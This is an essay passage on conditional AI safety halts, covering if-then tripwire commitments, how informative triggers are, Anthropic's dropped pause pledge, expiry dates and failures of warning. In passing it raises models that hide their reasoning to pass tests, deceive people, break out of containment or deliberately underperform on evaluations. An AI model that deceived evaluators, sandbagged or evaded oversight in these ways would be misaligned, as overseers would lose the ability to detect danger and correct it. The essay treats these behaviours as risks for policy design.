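Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator chooses a "tripwire" capability and agrees in advance which protections must be in place once a model has it. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months,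 and more than about a 10% chance of success with the model's help. The developer could then deploy the model only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do this would have to stop development, probably before the model reached the tripwire.

People on both sides of the disagreement about risk can accept this, because those who expect the capability soon also expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never appear expect to pay for little more than some tests.

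The same reasoning can apply to a general halt, provided the trigger is informative enough. Suppose a trigger would occur in 80% of futures that end in extinction and in 8% of those that don't. If it occurred, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should rise to about 3.7% and the AI experts' 3% to about 24%, both above the halt's threshold of 1.25%. If it didn't occur, the figures should fall to about 0.08% and 0.7%, both below the threshold. Either way, the two groups would agree on whether to halt, even though they would still disagree about the risk.

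Real triggers are probably less informative than the one in the example. Even one of the best cruxes in the 2023 collaboration was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between opponents. To accept a halt, the median superforecaster would need evidence at least 3.3 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, and the median sceptic from the collaboration would need a ratio of at least 10.5. Sceptics have no reason to agree to a halt based on a trigger they regard as weak evidence. People who start with a high estimate may also be dissatisfied. Someone who starts at 20% would still be at about 5% if the trigger in the example never occurred, and would want the halt anyway.

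Tests can also give the wrong answer. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky points out that a model may seem incapable until it is given better prompts, further training or more tools, or may seem capable because it has memorised similar problems. To guard against missed abilities, he proposes a buffer, with protections beginning when easier tests suggest that the tripwire is fairly near. A wide buffer is safer, but it means acting against developers whose models are not yet dangerous.

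### Will anyone obey the trigger?

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the new version drops the commitment to pause, and that the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

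Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities, and he suggested that early pledges include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to take the lead. A law would remove the pressure from competitors in the same country, because they would all have to halt. It wouldn't remove the pressure from abroad, and a government that feared losing a race might repeal its trigger for the same reason Anthropic dropped its own.

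Governments may also decide, once a trigger is met, that it was not so serious after all. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI deceives people, breaks out of containment in a toy experiment, or shows some ability to act as an agent. All of these have since happened, and development continued. The essay proposes that people act as if they had made that commitment.

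The example can also be read as showing that the trigger was badly chosen. Many useful and fairly harmless products have "some ability to act as an agent", and a law with that trigger would have stopped them. People in 2020 knew too little about later systems to choose triggers well, and people writing them today may have the same problem. A legislature could reduce this problem by updating the list of triggers every year, but each update should take effect before the next generation of models is tested, because a trigger hardly binds officials who can loosen it after seeing the results.

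Writing the rules in advance still seems better than improvising. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel gives a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. If governments are likely to act anyway, developers benefit from knowing beforehand what evidence will count against them and how they can contest it.

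### Expiry dates and review

A halt that expires after six months puts the burden of proof back on the government twice a year. To renew it, officials would have to show that the danger remains and that the halt is reducing it. They should also have to explain what the halt is for, a question Benson-Tilsen raises. If safety research has made no progress, renewal may only postpone the same risk, and e would be close to zero.

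Expiry dates also have drawbacks. A company that knows when a halt will end can keep buying chips and start a larger training run the day it ends. Some protections take years to build, so a six-month halt might impose much of the burden for little of the benefit. Legislators may also renew an emergency power out of habit. Requiring new evidence for each renewal, reviewed by someone who doesn't work for the government or the developers, would make that less likely.

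The reporting duty needs review more than an early expiry date, because its main purpose is to collect evidence over time. An agency that lost the power to require reports after a year would have little to compare. A reviewer could check whether the reports had changed any decision, and recommend repeal if they hadn't.

### What if there is no warning?

A halt triggered by danger signs is useless if the catastrophe comes before the signs do. Benson-Tilsen told Mother Jones that an AI smarter than its testers could hide its thoughts, in which case a dangerous model might pass every test. Progress might also be sudden. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which calls for an international agreement to halt at agreed danger signs, warns that another breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months of training. It concludes that the legal framework has to exist before then. One reader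 asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there.

Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expect smaller disasters to serve as warnings. If an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. But the panel most often expected these events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Officials would learn little from a power failure caused by a faulty system about whether a more capable model will try to escape control, so they might prepare for the wrong danger.

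Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper says triggers are designed for distinct, preventable catastrophes, not for harms that build up through many small incidents. If people gradually handed over decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back, there might be no point at which something had clearly gone wrong.

A triggered halt is less effective if a catastrophe could arrive without a usable warning. If half the risk is of this kind, a triggered halt can remove at most half as much risk as a halt imposed early enough to address all of it. That loss doesn't by itself justify an immediate halt, which would still require a probability of catastrophe above 1.25% on the stipulated figures and would burden people even if AI is safe.

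Governments would be justified in choosing triggers that don't depend on catching a model misbehaving. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord called the ability to read current models' reasoning an extraordinary safety advantage, and said that research which made that reasoning illegible in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. A government could make the loss of that ability a trigger for restrictions. It could also restrict a very large training run if the developer can't show that its tests would detect a model that was deliberately underperforming. In both cases, the restriction would apply because nobody can check the model, before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Sceptics will object that this puts the burden of proof on developers. It does, but developers would only have to show that a test works.
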